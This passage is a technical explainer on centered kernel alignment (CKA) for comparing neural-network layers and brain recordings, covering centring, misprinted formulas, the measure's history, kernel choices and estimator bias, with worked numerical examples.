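CKA performed better in Saha and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, students trained with CKA were 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points more accurate than students trained with the older penalty. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, the gain was 0.2 to 0.6 points. They used a single random seed, so the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. The weighting of the penalties also matters, because the older penalty includes a factor of 1/b² for batches of b images. With b = 128, this makes it 64 times smaller than the average of 1 − cosine over the rows, unless a larger weight compensates.

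They also trained students with the CKA penalty but without centring. The centred version was more accurate in all 24 combinations of student, teacher and dataset, by between 0.1 and 2.3 points. This comparison is more convincing than the one with the older method because only the centring changed. The uncentred version still beat the older penalty in 22 of the 24 combinations.

### Why centring must come first

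The example shows how badly skipping centring can distort the score. If we add 10 to every activation, the rows of X become (11, 10), (9, 10), (10, 11) and (10, 9), and Y becomes (11, 9, 11, 9). The distances between photographs don't change, but every dot product is now close to 200 in the first layer and close to 100 in the second. This makes the two tables almost proportional, with a cosine of 323,208/(802 × 404), or about 0.998.

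If we replace the brightness neuron with the cat-or-truck neuron, whose CKA with the first layer is exactly zero, and add 10 to every activation, the uncentred cosine is still 0.988. Without centring, scores of 0.707 and 0 thus become 0.998 and 0.988, and a reader would probably conclude that both pairs of layers are nearly identical. Layers that set negative values to zero can have this problem because their mean activations are almost always above zero.

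We have to subtract each neuron's mean before computing anything else, because centring only part of the calculation doesn't help. If we centre the tables for the numerator but compute the norms from the uncentred ones, the score is 8/324,009, or about 0.00002. Subtracting the overall mean of each Gram matrix, as in an ordinary correlation between the two lists of entries, gives 0.999 in the shifted example, which is even further from the right answer. The bright photographs still have longer rows than the dark ones in both layers, and this difference dominates the comparison.

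Omitting centring can also lower the score. In an example from Cortes and colleagues, a fraction α of the points lie at (−1, 0) with label −1, and the rest lie at (1, 0) with label +1. The similarity of two points is their dot product plus 1, and the score compares the table of similarities with the table of label products. The points separate perfectly by label, and the centred score is 1 for any mixture of the two groups. The uncentred score is √(α² + (1 − α)²), which falls to 0.707 when the groups are equally large.

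They then checked whether this matters on five real datasets. For each one, they computed the score between several kernels and the labels, and correlated it with the accuracy each kernel achieved. The centred score had a correlation of at least 0.94 with accuracy on every dataset. The uncentred score did almost as well on three datasets and somewhat worse on a fourth (0.86 against 0.96). On the fifth, splice, its correlation with accuracy was −0.45, so it tended to rate worse kernels higher. Skipping the centring is therefore often harmless, but you can't tell from the score alone when it isn't.

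### Misprinted formulas

Anyone who implements CKA from a paper should test the formula first. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, use linear CKA to measure how much each layer changes when a network learns a second task. They write that the score is invariant to isotropic scaling, but the formula they print has squared norms in the denominator:

‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖²_F ‖YᵀY‖²_F).

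Tripling X multiplies this numerator by 9 and the denominator by 81, so the score drops to a ninth. In the example, the printed formula gives 8/(8 × 16) = 0.0625 instead of 0.707, and ten copies of every neuron reduce it to 0.000625. The first layer's score with itself is 1/8. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because Ramasesh and colleagues treat their scores as similarities between 0 and 1, and the formula as printed would give tiny values for layers of realistic size.

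Other papers contain different slips. Roschmann and colleagues print the centring matrix as I − **11**ᵀ, without dividing by n. This matrix subtracts each column's sum instead of its mean, so it enlarges a constant offset instead of removing it. In their formula for CKA without centring, Saha and colleagues print the product of the two different Gram matrices under both square roots, so the ratio as written equals 1 for every pair of layers.

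A few checks catch all of these mistakes. A layer's score with itself should be 1, and its score with an unrelated layer should be lower. Tripling all activations of one layer, or adding 10 to them, should not change the score.

### Where the formula came from

For dot products, this score is decades older than its use on neural networks. Psychologists used it to check whether factors found in different studies were the same. A factor is an underlying trait that helps explain people's scores on many tests, and its loadings are numbers that describe how strongly each test depends on it. Tucker (1951), in *A Method for Synthesis of Factor Analysis Studies*, compared factors by what amounts to the cosine between their lists of loadings. According to *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, Cyril Burt had already introduced the measure in 1948 as an "unadjusted correlation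 coefficient", though it became known as Tucker's congruence coefficient.

Linear CKA is this coefficient applied to the entries of two centred Gram matrices. "Unadjusted" means that the formula doesn't subtract the mean of each list first. Subtracting it would change nothing for centred Gram matrices, because their entries already add up to zero, so CKA is also the ordinary correlation between the entries of the two matrices.

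Statisticians arrived at the same ratio by comparing configurations of points. Robert and Escoufier (1976), in *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods*, considered two sets of measurements on the same n individuals. Each set places the individuals as n points in its own space, and the two spaces may differ in dimension. They measured the similarity of the two configurations with the RV coefficient, which Escoufier had introduced a few years earlier. If we replace individuals with examples and measurements with neurons, we are comparing two layers, and for centred data the RV coefficient is linear CKA.

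If each layer has only one neuron, the RV coefficient is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two neurons, so neurons with a correlation of 0.5 have a CKA of 0.25.

In machine learning, Cristianini, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2002) arrived at the formula in *On Kernel-Target Alignment* while looking for a way to choose a kernel for a classification task without training a classifier for every option. They built an ideal table whose entries are 1 for two examples of the same class and −1 for two examples of different classes, and measured the cosine between this table and each kernel's Gram matrix. The cosine is normalised, but the matrices are not centred as they are in HSIC, an unnormalised score that followed in 2005.

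Cortes and colleagues combined centring and normalisation for general kernels and called both steps critical. They also report that earlier proofs linking high uncentred alignment to good classifiers were wrong, and they prove corresponding results for centred alignment. Kornblith and colleagues noted that CKA with a dot-product kernel is equivalent to the RV coefficient and Tucker's congruence coefficient, so the linear score was already known in statistics.

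### What normalisation leaves

CKA divides each Gram matrix by a single number, so it can't correct for neurons of unequal scale within a layer. If we multiply only the cat neuron's activations by 10, the layer's CKA with the brightness neuron falls from 0.707 to 0.505. This is almost the 0.5 that the cat neuron would score on its own, because the truck neuron now contributes very little to the layer's Gram matrix.

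Kornblith and colleagues accept this because they want the score to reflect how much the activations vary along each direction. Anyone who disagrees can first divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, but the result then depends on which directions correspond to individual neurons, so rotating a layer before standardising it can change its score.

Some pairs of layers also can't reach a score of 1, however well they match. A single neuron can line up with only one direction of another layer, so if that layer spreads its variance evenly over d directions, CKA can't exceed 1/√d. The brightness neuron's 0.707 is the highest score any single neuron could get with the first layer of the example. Statisticians have proposed an adjusted RV coefficient that divides by the largest numerator possible given how each layer's variance is spread over its principal components. It would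 give 1 here. That is an improvement only if we don't want a difference in the number of directions to count as dissimilarity.

Even after normalisation, width affects the score when examples are few. When a layer has many more neurons than there are examples, random noise places the examples at nearly equal distances from one another, so two unrelated layers of noise have nearly proportional Gram matrices. With 100 examples, they score about 0.09 if each layer has 10 neurons and about 0.9 if each has 900. Much of the excess comes from the diagonal entries, which compare each example with itself. Cristianini and colleagues had already noted that these entries carry too much weight in finite samples. Corrections can reduce the bias, but Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA removes it completely.

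## Which directions of activation decide a linear CKA score, and what other kernels change

Linear CKA weights the directions of activation in both layers by their variance, so a few large principal components often determine the score. Other kernels change which pairs of examples affect the score, but each adds a setting to choose.

### Components weighted by variance

Rotating a layer leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, so we can turn the axes of activation space onto the principal components before computing it. The column for component i then lists how far each example lies along that component. We can write this column as √λᵢ uᵢ, where uᵢ is a list of length 1 and λᵢ is the sum of the squared positions, which equals n − 1 times the variance along the component. The Gram matrix becomes a sum with one term per component:

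K = Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ, and for the other layer L = Σⱼ μⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ.

To get the raw score, we multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up. For one pair of components, with a and b running over the examples, this gives

Σₐ Σ_b (uₐu_b)(vₐv_b) = (Σₐ uₐvₐ)² = (u·v)²,

which is the squared correlation between the examples' positions along the two components. It is 1 if the components order and space the examples identically (or in exact reverse) and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Components of the same layer are always uncorrelated, so ‖K‖_F is √(Σλᵢ²). Putting these together gives the form that Kornblith and colleagues derive from the singular value decomposition:

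CKA = ΣᵢΣⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢλᵢ²) √(Σⱼμⱼ²)).

In the example of the four photographs, the first layer has two components, the cat and truck neurons, each with λ = 2. The second layer has only one, the brightness neuron, with μ = 4. The squared correlation between the brightness neuron and each of the other two is 0.5, so the numerator is 2 × 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 8, as before.

Suppose two layers have eleven components each. In each layer, one component has a variance that we can choose, and the other ten each have a variance of 1. The table shows the score when the layers agree perfectly on the adjustable component and are uncorrelated on the other ten, and then the score when they agree perfectly on the other ten and are uncorrelated on the adjustable one.

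| Variance of the adjustable component | Share of total variance | CKA if only this component matches | CKA if only the other ten match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 90 | 90% | 0.999 | 0.001 |

In the last row, ten of the eleven components have nothing in common, but CKA is still 0.999. If the ten small components match and the large one doesn't, CKA is 0.001. Without the variances in the formula, the third column would be 1/11 in every row, the mean squared correlation that CCA gives.

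The middle row is perhaps more worrying, since a component with half the variance isn't unusual. The score is 0.91 rather than 0.5 because a matching component contributes the product of its variances in the two layers, or the variance squared when they are equal. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derive this quadratic dependence in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* and contrast it with a score based on the best rotation of one layer onto the other. That score depends only linearly on the variance, so it would be 0.5 in the middle row and 0.9 in the last.

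### What a high score can miss

Cloos and colleagues also observed this effect during optimisation. They started from random noise, adjusted it step by step to maximise its CKA with a reference dataset, and tracked how well it reproduced each principal component of the reference. It reproduced the largest component early, but the smaller one only when the score was already high, much later than when they maximised a rotation-based score instead. When they gave the two components roughly equal variance, the optimised data reproduced both.

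The delay follows from the formula, because a dataset that reproduces only the larger of two components scores λ₁/√(λ₁² + λ₂²). If the larger component has ten times the variance of the smaller, that score is already 0.995, so adding the smaller component can raise it by at most 0.005.

The missing components may be the ones that matter. In one experiment, data were optimised to have a high CKA score with brain recordings from monkeys attending to either the colour or the motion of a stimulus. Even when CKA was close to 1, a classifier was less accurate at identifying which of the two the monkey was attending to from the optimised data than from the recordings. Cloos and colleagues found no single threshold for a good score across the measures and the five neural datasets they tried. Nobody trains a network solely to maximise its CKA with a brain recording, so the experiment shows that data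 can score highly without these components, but not how often real networks do so.

Variance weighting can also hide a real match. Suppose one layer has ten copies of the cat neuron and one truck neuron, and another has one cat neuron and ten copies of the truck neuron. Both contain the same two features, but their CKA is (20 × 2 + 2 × 20)/(20² + 2²) = 0.198. With a hundred copies it falls to 0.02. The normalisation cancels the effect of copying only when every neuron is copied the same number of times. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that duplication alone can push linear CKA towards zero for pairs of networks that compute the same function.

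Strong noise can also lower a CKA score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two identical representations and adds strong, irrelevant noise to one of them. If the noise spreads over many neurons, the noisy layer's Gram matrix approaches a multiple of the identity matrix. CKA then can't exceed roughly √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in the clean representation and n is the number of examples. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the limit is about 0.1, even though the noisy layer still contains the whole clean representation.

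### How many components two networks share

The variance-weighted form lets us break a score down by component. Multiplying K by its own component uᵢ gives λᵢuᵢ, which points in the same direction as uᵢ. Kornblith and colleagues multiplied the other network's Gram matrix, L, by uᵢ and measured the length of the result and its cosine with uᵢ. If the length is close to λᵢ and the cosine is close to 1, the two networks represent that component similarly. Multiplying the length by the cosine and by λᵢ gives the amount that component i adds to the raw score.

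They did this for two small convolutional networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. The largest components were similar in both networks, while the smaller ones diverged. In every layer, the shared part had far fewer dimensions than the layer had neurons. It had about 10 dimensions in the 64-neuron penultimate layer.

CKA picks up more than class separation in these networks. In a related design, Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately within each class and averaged the results, and the pattern across layers looked much like the one for all examples together. At the penultimate layer, whose output only feeds the final classifier, the networks may well share little beyond the directions that separate CIFAR-10's ten classes. But the figure of "about 10" is read from a plot for a single pair of networks, with no stated cut-off.

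In language models, even fewer components may determine the score. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compares neighbouring layers using CKA and, separately, the CCA correlation between their top principal components. The CCA curve closely follows the CKA curve, including sharp drops at layers 4 and 12, when it is computed from the top three components, but not from the top ten. One combination of model and dataset needed four components, with a correlation of 0.788 between the curves. The paper attributes most of the shift between layers to the second and third components. A sudden drop in CKA between two layers may therefore reflect a change in two or three directions out of thousands.

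Kornblith and colleagues leave open whether other weights would suit some purposes better than the variances. Another option is to change the kernel.

### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

The dot product counts distant examples heavily, because an example far from the average has large dot products with many others. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called a Gaussian kernel, does the reverse. It sets

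Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²)),

where xᵢ is example i's row of activations. The similarity is 1 for two examples at the same point, 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls, and beyond a few bandwidths all distances look the same.

With a fixed bandwidth σ, the score would again depend on the scale of a layer's activations. Tripling them would move a pair of examples from a distance of σ to 3σ and cut its similarity from 0.61 to 0.01, and dividing the table by its norm wouldn't undo that. Kornblith and colleagues therefore set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, separately for each layer. Tripling the activations then triples both the median distance and σ, so every ratio ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖/σ and the whole table stay the same.

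The fraction still has to come from somewhere. For the four photographs, these are the scores of the first layer with the cat-or-truck neuron, which linear CKA missed entirely, and with the brightness neuron:

| Bandwidth as a multiple of the median distance | CKA with the cat-or-truck neuron | CKA with the brightness neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| 0.4 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.697 |
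| 2 | 0.044 | 0.706 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.707 |
| Linear CKA | 0 | 0.707 |

At moderate bandwidths the RBF kernel detects the nonlinear relationship. At a bandwidth of 0.2, however, the two neurons get the same score. This bandwidth is so narrow that each photograph in the first layer resembles only itself, and the Gram matrix is practically the identity matrix. If the same happened in both layers, CKA would be close to 1 even if the layers were unrelated.

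Kornblith and colleagues report that RBF and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, although the RBF kernel was clearly worse at matching layers at the narrowest of their three bandwidths. They used linear CKA by default, as most researchers have since.

### Why wide bandwidths give linear CKA

In the lower rows of the table, each doubling of the bandwidth σ cuts the cat-or-truck neuron's score to about a quarter. Alvarez (2022), in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proves more generally that for any two layers, the difference between RBF CKA and linear CKA shrinks in proportion to 1/σ² as σ grows.

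The proof rests on centring. When σ is large, the exponent is small, and exp(−u) is approximately 1 − u. Each entry of the table is then about

1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²).

Centring removes the constant 1, leaving the table of squared distances multiplied by −1/2 and divided by σ². Centring also turns the squared distances multiplied by −1/2 into exactly the centred table of dot products. The result is therefore the centred linear Gram matrix divided by σ², and normalisation cancels the σ². The remaining error comes from the terms left out of the approximation.

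The result fails without centring. Alvarez gives a two-example case in which the uncentred linear score is 3/√14, or about 0.80, while the uncentred RBF score is 1 at every bandwidth.

How wide the RBF bandwidth σ must be for RBF CKA to approximate linear CKA depends on the data. Alvarez defines a layer's eccentricity as the largest distance between any two examples divided by the median distance, and uses ρ for the larger of the two layers' eccentricities. With σ measured in median distances, the gap between RBF and linear CKA is at most a constant times (ρ/σ)², provided σ is at least ρ/2. He recommends choosing σ below ρ to detect nonlinear relationships. Outliers and separate clusters raise ρ, which widens the range of such bandwidths. In layers with very many dimensions, distances tend to be nearly equal, so ρ is close to 1 and RBF CKA with a bandwidth of several median distances is almost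 the same as linear CKA.

This theorem guarantees very little at the bandwidths Kornblith and colleagues used, which were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 of the median distance, because ρ is never below 1. The small difference they saw between the kernels is therefore a property of their networks and needs some other explanation, although *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) connects it to the theorem.

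### Keeping only near neighbours

An RBF kernel with a narrow bandwidth favours near neighbours gradually. Other variants cut off everything else.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) asked whether image models and language models grow more alike as they improve. Their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same type. They concluded that CKA was too strict for their purpose because it also compares how two models place unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, relative to each other.

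Their centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) keeps the dot products but drops most of the pairs. It works as follows.

1. For each example i, find its k nearest neighbours in each layer.
2. Keep the pair (i, j) only if j is among those neighbours in both layers.
3. Add up KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ over the pairs that remain.
4. Divide by the square root of the product of each layer's sum with itself, as in CKA.

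Each layer's sum with itself runs over all of that layer's own neighbours, so neighbours that the other layer lacks lower the score. If k covers all the examples, CKNNA drops only the diagonal and is essentially CKA again. Replacing every remaining product with 1 gives a simpler measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours, which is the average fraction of neighbours that the two layers share.

Huh and colleagues fed images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, using 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia, and varied k. With k near 1,024, the link between a language model's quality and its CKNNA with the vision models was inconclusive. As k got smaller, the trend became clearer and more consistent across models. They plotted each trend in units of its own standard deviation, so the plot shows how regular the increase was, not how large. The best mutual nearest-neighbour score with k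 = 10 was only 0.16 out of 1, and they say they don't know whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. The choice of measure mattered much less when they compared 78 vision models with one another, because most measures ranked the pairs similarly.

The drawback of CKNNA is that it adds a setting, k, which strongly affects the score. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) finds that CKNNA rises steadily with k, though the ordering of the models hardly changes. Comparing models at one fixed k is therefore fairly safe, but we can't interpret a CKNNA of 0.3 without knowing k.

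The mutual-neighbour score also depends on the number of examples. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, but ten out of a million are the closest 0.001%, which is a much finer test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million image–text pairs and found that the trend with language-model quality weakens as the collection grows. This doesn't refute convergence, but the agreement may be mostly about coarse neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also points out that the score compares which examples are close, not how close they are, so two layers can have identical neighbour lists and very different distances.

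### Manifold-approximated kernel alignment

A layer's activations often lie near a manifold, a curved surface of much lower dimension than the full activation space. Points that are close in a straight line can be far apart along the manifold, like points on neighbouring turns of a spiral. Islam and colleagues designed manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA) to take this shape into account when comparing layers.

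Islam and colleagues borrow their kernel from UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Each example has nonzero similarity only to its k nearest neighbours, and k is the only setting. The closest neighbour gets the highest similarity, and the others get less the farther they are beyond it. A separate scale for each example makes every row of the kernel matrix add up to the same total, so an isolated example counts as much as one in a crowd. The matrix isn't symmetric, because an outlier's nearest neighbour usually has closer neighbours of its own. Islam and colleagues centre only the rows. Since all rows have the same total, this subtracts the same small number from every entry, and they can compute the score without filling in the zeros.

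They compared MKA with RBF CKA with the bandwidth set to the median distance, RBF CKA with a narrower bandwidth, and kCKA, an intermediate version that uses an RBF kernel but keeps only the k nearest neighbours.

One test used 1,000 points on a spiral and 1,000 on an S-shaped curve, matched by their position along each curve. CKA at the median bandwidth gave a low score when the two curves corresponded and a higher one when the S had been distorted so far that no curve was left. The other three versions correctly gave the corresponding curves the higher score. In another test, 500 points lay on five concentric rings, which collapsed onto one another in stages until one remained. Median-bandwidth CKA failed to track the collapse. MKA ranked the stages correctly at every k tested, whereas kCKA did so only at small k.

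Another test used pairs of Gaussian clouds with no correspondence between their points. CKA still rose with the number of dimensions, while MKA stayed fairly steady.

A fourth test is harder to interpret. Islam and colleagues took data that formed two separate clouds and moved one further away. CKA fell as the distance grew, even with a narrow bandwidth, while MKA settled at a higher, constant value. They count this as a failure of CKA because the neighbourhoods hadn't changed. But MKA is stable because it discards the distance between the clouds, and someone who cares how far apart a layer places cats and trucks would want the score to reflect that distance.

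On real networks the advantage is smaller. Islam and colleagues ran the ReSi benchmark, a collection of six tests of similarity measures on image, language and graph models. MKA had the best average rank on images, CKA was clearly the best on language, and on graphs MKA was level with kCKA and narrow-bandwidth CKA. Every version did poorly on some tests, including one that measures whether the similarity of two networks tracks the difference in their accuracy. Across seven image architectures, the correlations on that test ranged from −0.14 to 0.26 for MKA and from −0.26 to 0.36 for linear CKA, and both averaged close to zero.

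## Error from having few examples or few neurons

Studies usually compute CKA from a sample of inputs, and sometimes from a sample of neurons too. The plug-in estimate, which applies the formula directly to the sample, is too high when there are few examples. Having few neurons usually lowers it.

### Similarity between unrelated layers

If two layers produce only noise, with every entry of X and Y drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, we want their CKA score to be close to 0.

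Each diagonal entry of K is a sum of p₁ squares and comes to about p₁. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p₁ products of unrelated numbers. It averages 0, but its square averages p₁. With n diagonal entries and about n² others,

‖K‖²_F ≈ np₁² + n²p₁ = np₁(n + p₁),

and the same holds for L with p₂. In ⟨K, L⟩, the off-diagonal products cancel on average, which leaves n diagonal products of about p₁p₂ each. Therefore

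CKA ≈ np₁p₂ / √(np₁(n + p₁) · np₂(n + p₂)) = √(p₁p₂/((n + p₁)(n + p₂))).

For two layers of the same width p, this is p/(n + p).

| Width of both layers | CKA of noise, 1,000 examples | CKA of noise, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 512 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Normalisation cancels the effect of copying every neuron, but a layer's width still affects the score through the diagonals of the Gram matrices. A search for the best-matching layer can therefore favour wider layers, as it could with the unnormalised score. With 1,000 examples, a noise layer of 512 neurons has a CKA of 0.14 with a noise layer of 64 neurons and 0.52 with one of 4,096.

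Noise is the worst case for a given width, because it spreads its variance evenly over all directions. For other Gaussian activations, the same derivation gives the same formula with p replaced by the participation ratio,

γ = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along principal component i. If a layer spreads its variance evenly over d directions and has none elsewhere, γ equals d. A layer of 4,096 neurons with a participation ratio of 50 would score only about 0.05 with an unrelated layer of the same kind at 1,000 examples. So a wide layer doesn't always have a large error, but we can't rule one out without checking.

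### Leaving out comparisons of an example with itself

In the noise calculation, the whole numerator came from the diagonal. In a table built from n photographs, the diagonal holds the n of the n² entries that compare a photograph with itself, and these entries are large in any layer. If we drew two photographs at random from a practically endless supply, they would never be the same one.

Deleting the diagonals after centring isn't quite enough, because each row mean already includes the example's similarity with itself. Le Song and co-workers therefore start from the uncentred Gram matrices and set their diagonals to zero, which gives K̃ and L̃. Their unbiased estimate of HSIC is

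HSICᵤ(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·**1**ᵀK̃L̃**1**/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The first term sums the products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ over pairs of different examples. The other two terms do the centring. One multiplies the total of K̃ by the total of L̃, and the other multiplies each example's row total in K̃ by its row total in L̃ and sums the results. The divisors make the whole expression a combination of averages over different examples, so no example is compared with itself. The formula needs at least four examples.

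Debiased CKA uses this estimate in all three places:

CKAᵤ = HSICᵤ(K, L) / √(HSICᵤ(K, K) · HSICᵤ(L, L)).

The four photographs are just enough to compute the debiased estimate. For the first layer and the brightness neuron, tr(K̃L̃) is 4, and every row in both tables sums to −1, so each table sums to −4. HSICᵤ is therefore (4 + 16/6 − 4)/4 = 2/3. The layers' HSICᵤ values with themselves are 2/3 and 8/3, so debiased CKA is 0.5, compared with 0.707 for the plug-in estimate.

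For the cat-or-truck neuron, the plug-in estimate is 0 and debiased CKA is −1. Apart from the diagonal, the only nonzero entries in the first layer's table are the negative ones between the bright and dark versions of the same subject. The cat-or-truck neuron gives those two versions the same activation, so its table has positive entries there. Four examples are too few for a reliable score, and the correction also assumes that they come from a much larger collection. If these four photographs were the whole collection, the plug-in estimates of 0.707 and 0 would be correct.

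When two layers are unrelated, their true score is zero, so an unbiased estimate must be negative in some samples to balance the positive estimates in others. The plug-in raw score is a sum of squares, so in this case it can only err upwards. For independent Gaussian noise, debiased CKA varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √2/n. With 1,000 examples that is 0.0014, so a score of −0.001 indicates no detectable similarity. Replacing negative scores with zero would bring the upward bias back into any average of the scores.

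### Minibatch CKA

Minibatch CKA, which Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith introduced in 2021, uses the same correction to save memory. It computes the three HSICᵤ values for each small batch of data, averages each of them over all batches, and then takes the ratio. HSICᵤ has the same expected value at any batch size, so the averages approach the right values as the number of batches grows.

Averaging plug-in scores over batches would not remove their bias. Two noise layers of 4,096 neurons score about 0.94 in batches of 256, and the average over a thousand batches is still 0.94.

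Computing the score in batches saves memory but loses some precision, because it never compares examples from different batches. For 10,000 examples, 39 batches of 256 contain about 1.3 million of the 50 million pairs. For unrelated layers, this raises the standard deviation of the score from about 0.00014 to 0.0009, which hardly matters unless the similarities of interest are tiny. A second pass through the data with different batches recovers some of the missing pairs.

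### Random and shuffled brain recordings

The bias is worst in neuroscience, where a scanner may record thousands of values for each of a few hundred images. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) first compared a random table of 1,024 examples and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had 10 to 250,000 columns. The plug-in score rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. The modified RV coefficient, an older correction for dot products that deletes the diagonals of the Gram matrices, also stayed at zero.

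By the formula above, the plug-in score in this test should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 and then level off, because the first table's width limits it. The score approaches 1 only if both layers have many more neurons than there are examples.

They then compared brain recordings with two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. Three people had viewed 720 of the images in a functional MRI scanner, which measures activity in small volumes called voxels. Another three had viewed 1,854 images while 39 sensors over the back of the head measured magnetic fields (MEG). They made each comparison with the real recordings, with the same recordings in shuffled order, and with random numbers in place of the recordings.

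- Plug-in CKA was high for random numbers. For the MRI data, it was only slightly higher with the real order than with the shuffled one, and for MEG the two were equal.
- Debiased CKA was zero for random numbers and for shuffled recordings. It was small but positive for the real MRI data and showed nothing for MEG.

Only the debiased score reproduced the familiar finding that early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers. Region size alone could have produced a spurious pattern in the plug-in scores. The primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average and the left fusiform face area had 112. The noise formula gives random data with 997 voxels a score about twice as high as random data with 112 voxels, whichever layer they are compared with.

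To check the correction further, Murphy and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the images. The scores between the primary visual cortex and early layers fell steadily. The amount of shuffling made no difference for a region that had shown no debiased similarity.

They suggest that plug-in CKA partly detects a generic structure in brain data, such as the typical response to looking at any image. There is a simpler explanation. Averaged over all possible shuffles, plug-in CKA is exactly

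√(γ̂₁γ̂₂)/(n − 1),

where γ̂₁ and γ̂₂ are the participation ratios computed from the sample. For the four photographs and the brightness neuron this is √2/3, or 0.47, so most of the 0.707 was there before the photographs were matched up. The shuffled score therefore depends only on how evenly each table spreads its variance, and any data with the same spread would give the same average, whether or not it came from a brain.

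### When the neurons are a sample too

An electrode array records a few hundred neurons out of many millions. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that debiased CKA corrects for the choice of images but not for the choice of neurons. Two separate random samples of Q neurons from the same population represent the same thing, so their true score is 1, but their debiased CKA will be lower.

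The reason lies in the denominator. Divide each Gram matrix by the number of neurons, so that linear HSIC becomes a mean squared covariance over pairs of neurons, and suppose that every neuron has variance 1. In the numerator, each pair has one neuron from each sample. In HSIC(K, K), both neurons come from the same sample, and Q of the Q² pairs match a neuron with itself. Those pairs have a squared covariance of 1, while pairs of different neurons average only 1/γ. The mean is then

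1/Q + (1 − 1/Q)/γ = (1/γ)(1 + (γ − 1)/Q),

which is too large by the factor in the last bracket. The same happens in the other layer, so debiased CKA is on average about

CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)).

If γ is 300 and we record 200 neurons from each population, a true score of 1 comes out as 0.40. With 2,000 neurons, it comes out as 0.87. Showing more images doesn't reduce this error.

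Noise was a poor test of whether debiased CKA depends on the number of neurons, because the same error factor multiplies the true score, which is zero for noise. Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA stayed at zero for every width in this test and concluded that width no longer affected it. Chun and colleagues show that width does affect it whenever the layers have something in common.

The remedy for having few neurons is to leave out the pairs that match a neuron with itself, just as Song's estimator leaves out the pairs that match an example with itself. The numerator needs this correction only when both recordings contain the same neurons, as when an experimenter compares two trials from one electrode array.

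They tried this on recordings from two monkeys, with about 1,000 electrodes each across three visual areas: V1, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), in order of processing. They split the electrodes of one area in one animal into separate sets and compared them. The plug-in and debiased scores were well below 1 and changed with the number of electrodes, while the corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes. When they compared the two animals, the corrected score was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT.

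The best-matching layer of an artificial network usually had a lower score with IT than with V1, but IT also differs more from one monkey to the next. Relative to the similarity between monkeys, the networks matched V1, V4 and IT about equally well. The older estimators could not have shown this, because their scores for V4 and IT were still changing when all the electrodes were in use.

We also can't repair a debiased score by measuring γ and multiplying by the missing factor, because a small sample distorts γ too. According to Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, the measured participation ratio roughly follows

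1/γ̂ ≈ 1/n + 1/Q + 1/γ

when all three numbers are large and no neuron or example dominates. With 1,000 examples, 200 neurons and a true value of 300, it comes out at about 107. Anyone who used that number would expect a true score of 1 to appear as 0.65 rather than 0.40, and would correct by far too little.

Most comparisons of artificial networks don't need this correction. If we have recorded every neuron in each layer and want to know how similar these particular layers are, there are no missing neurons to correct for. The corrected CKA would instead estimate similarity for a hypothetical larger population of neurons, sometimes badly. In the example of the four photographs, the cat neuron and the truck neuron have zero covariance. The correction leaves out the pairs that match a neuron with itself, so the first layer's mean squared covariance would be 0 and CKA would divide by zero.

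### Why no estimator of CKA is unbiased

Some bias remains after both corrections, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not unbiased. Xiong and colleagues prove that no other formula can remove this bias.

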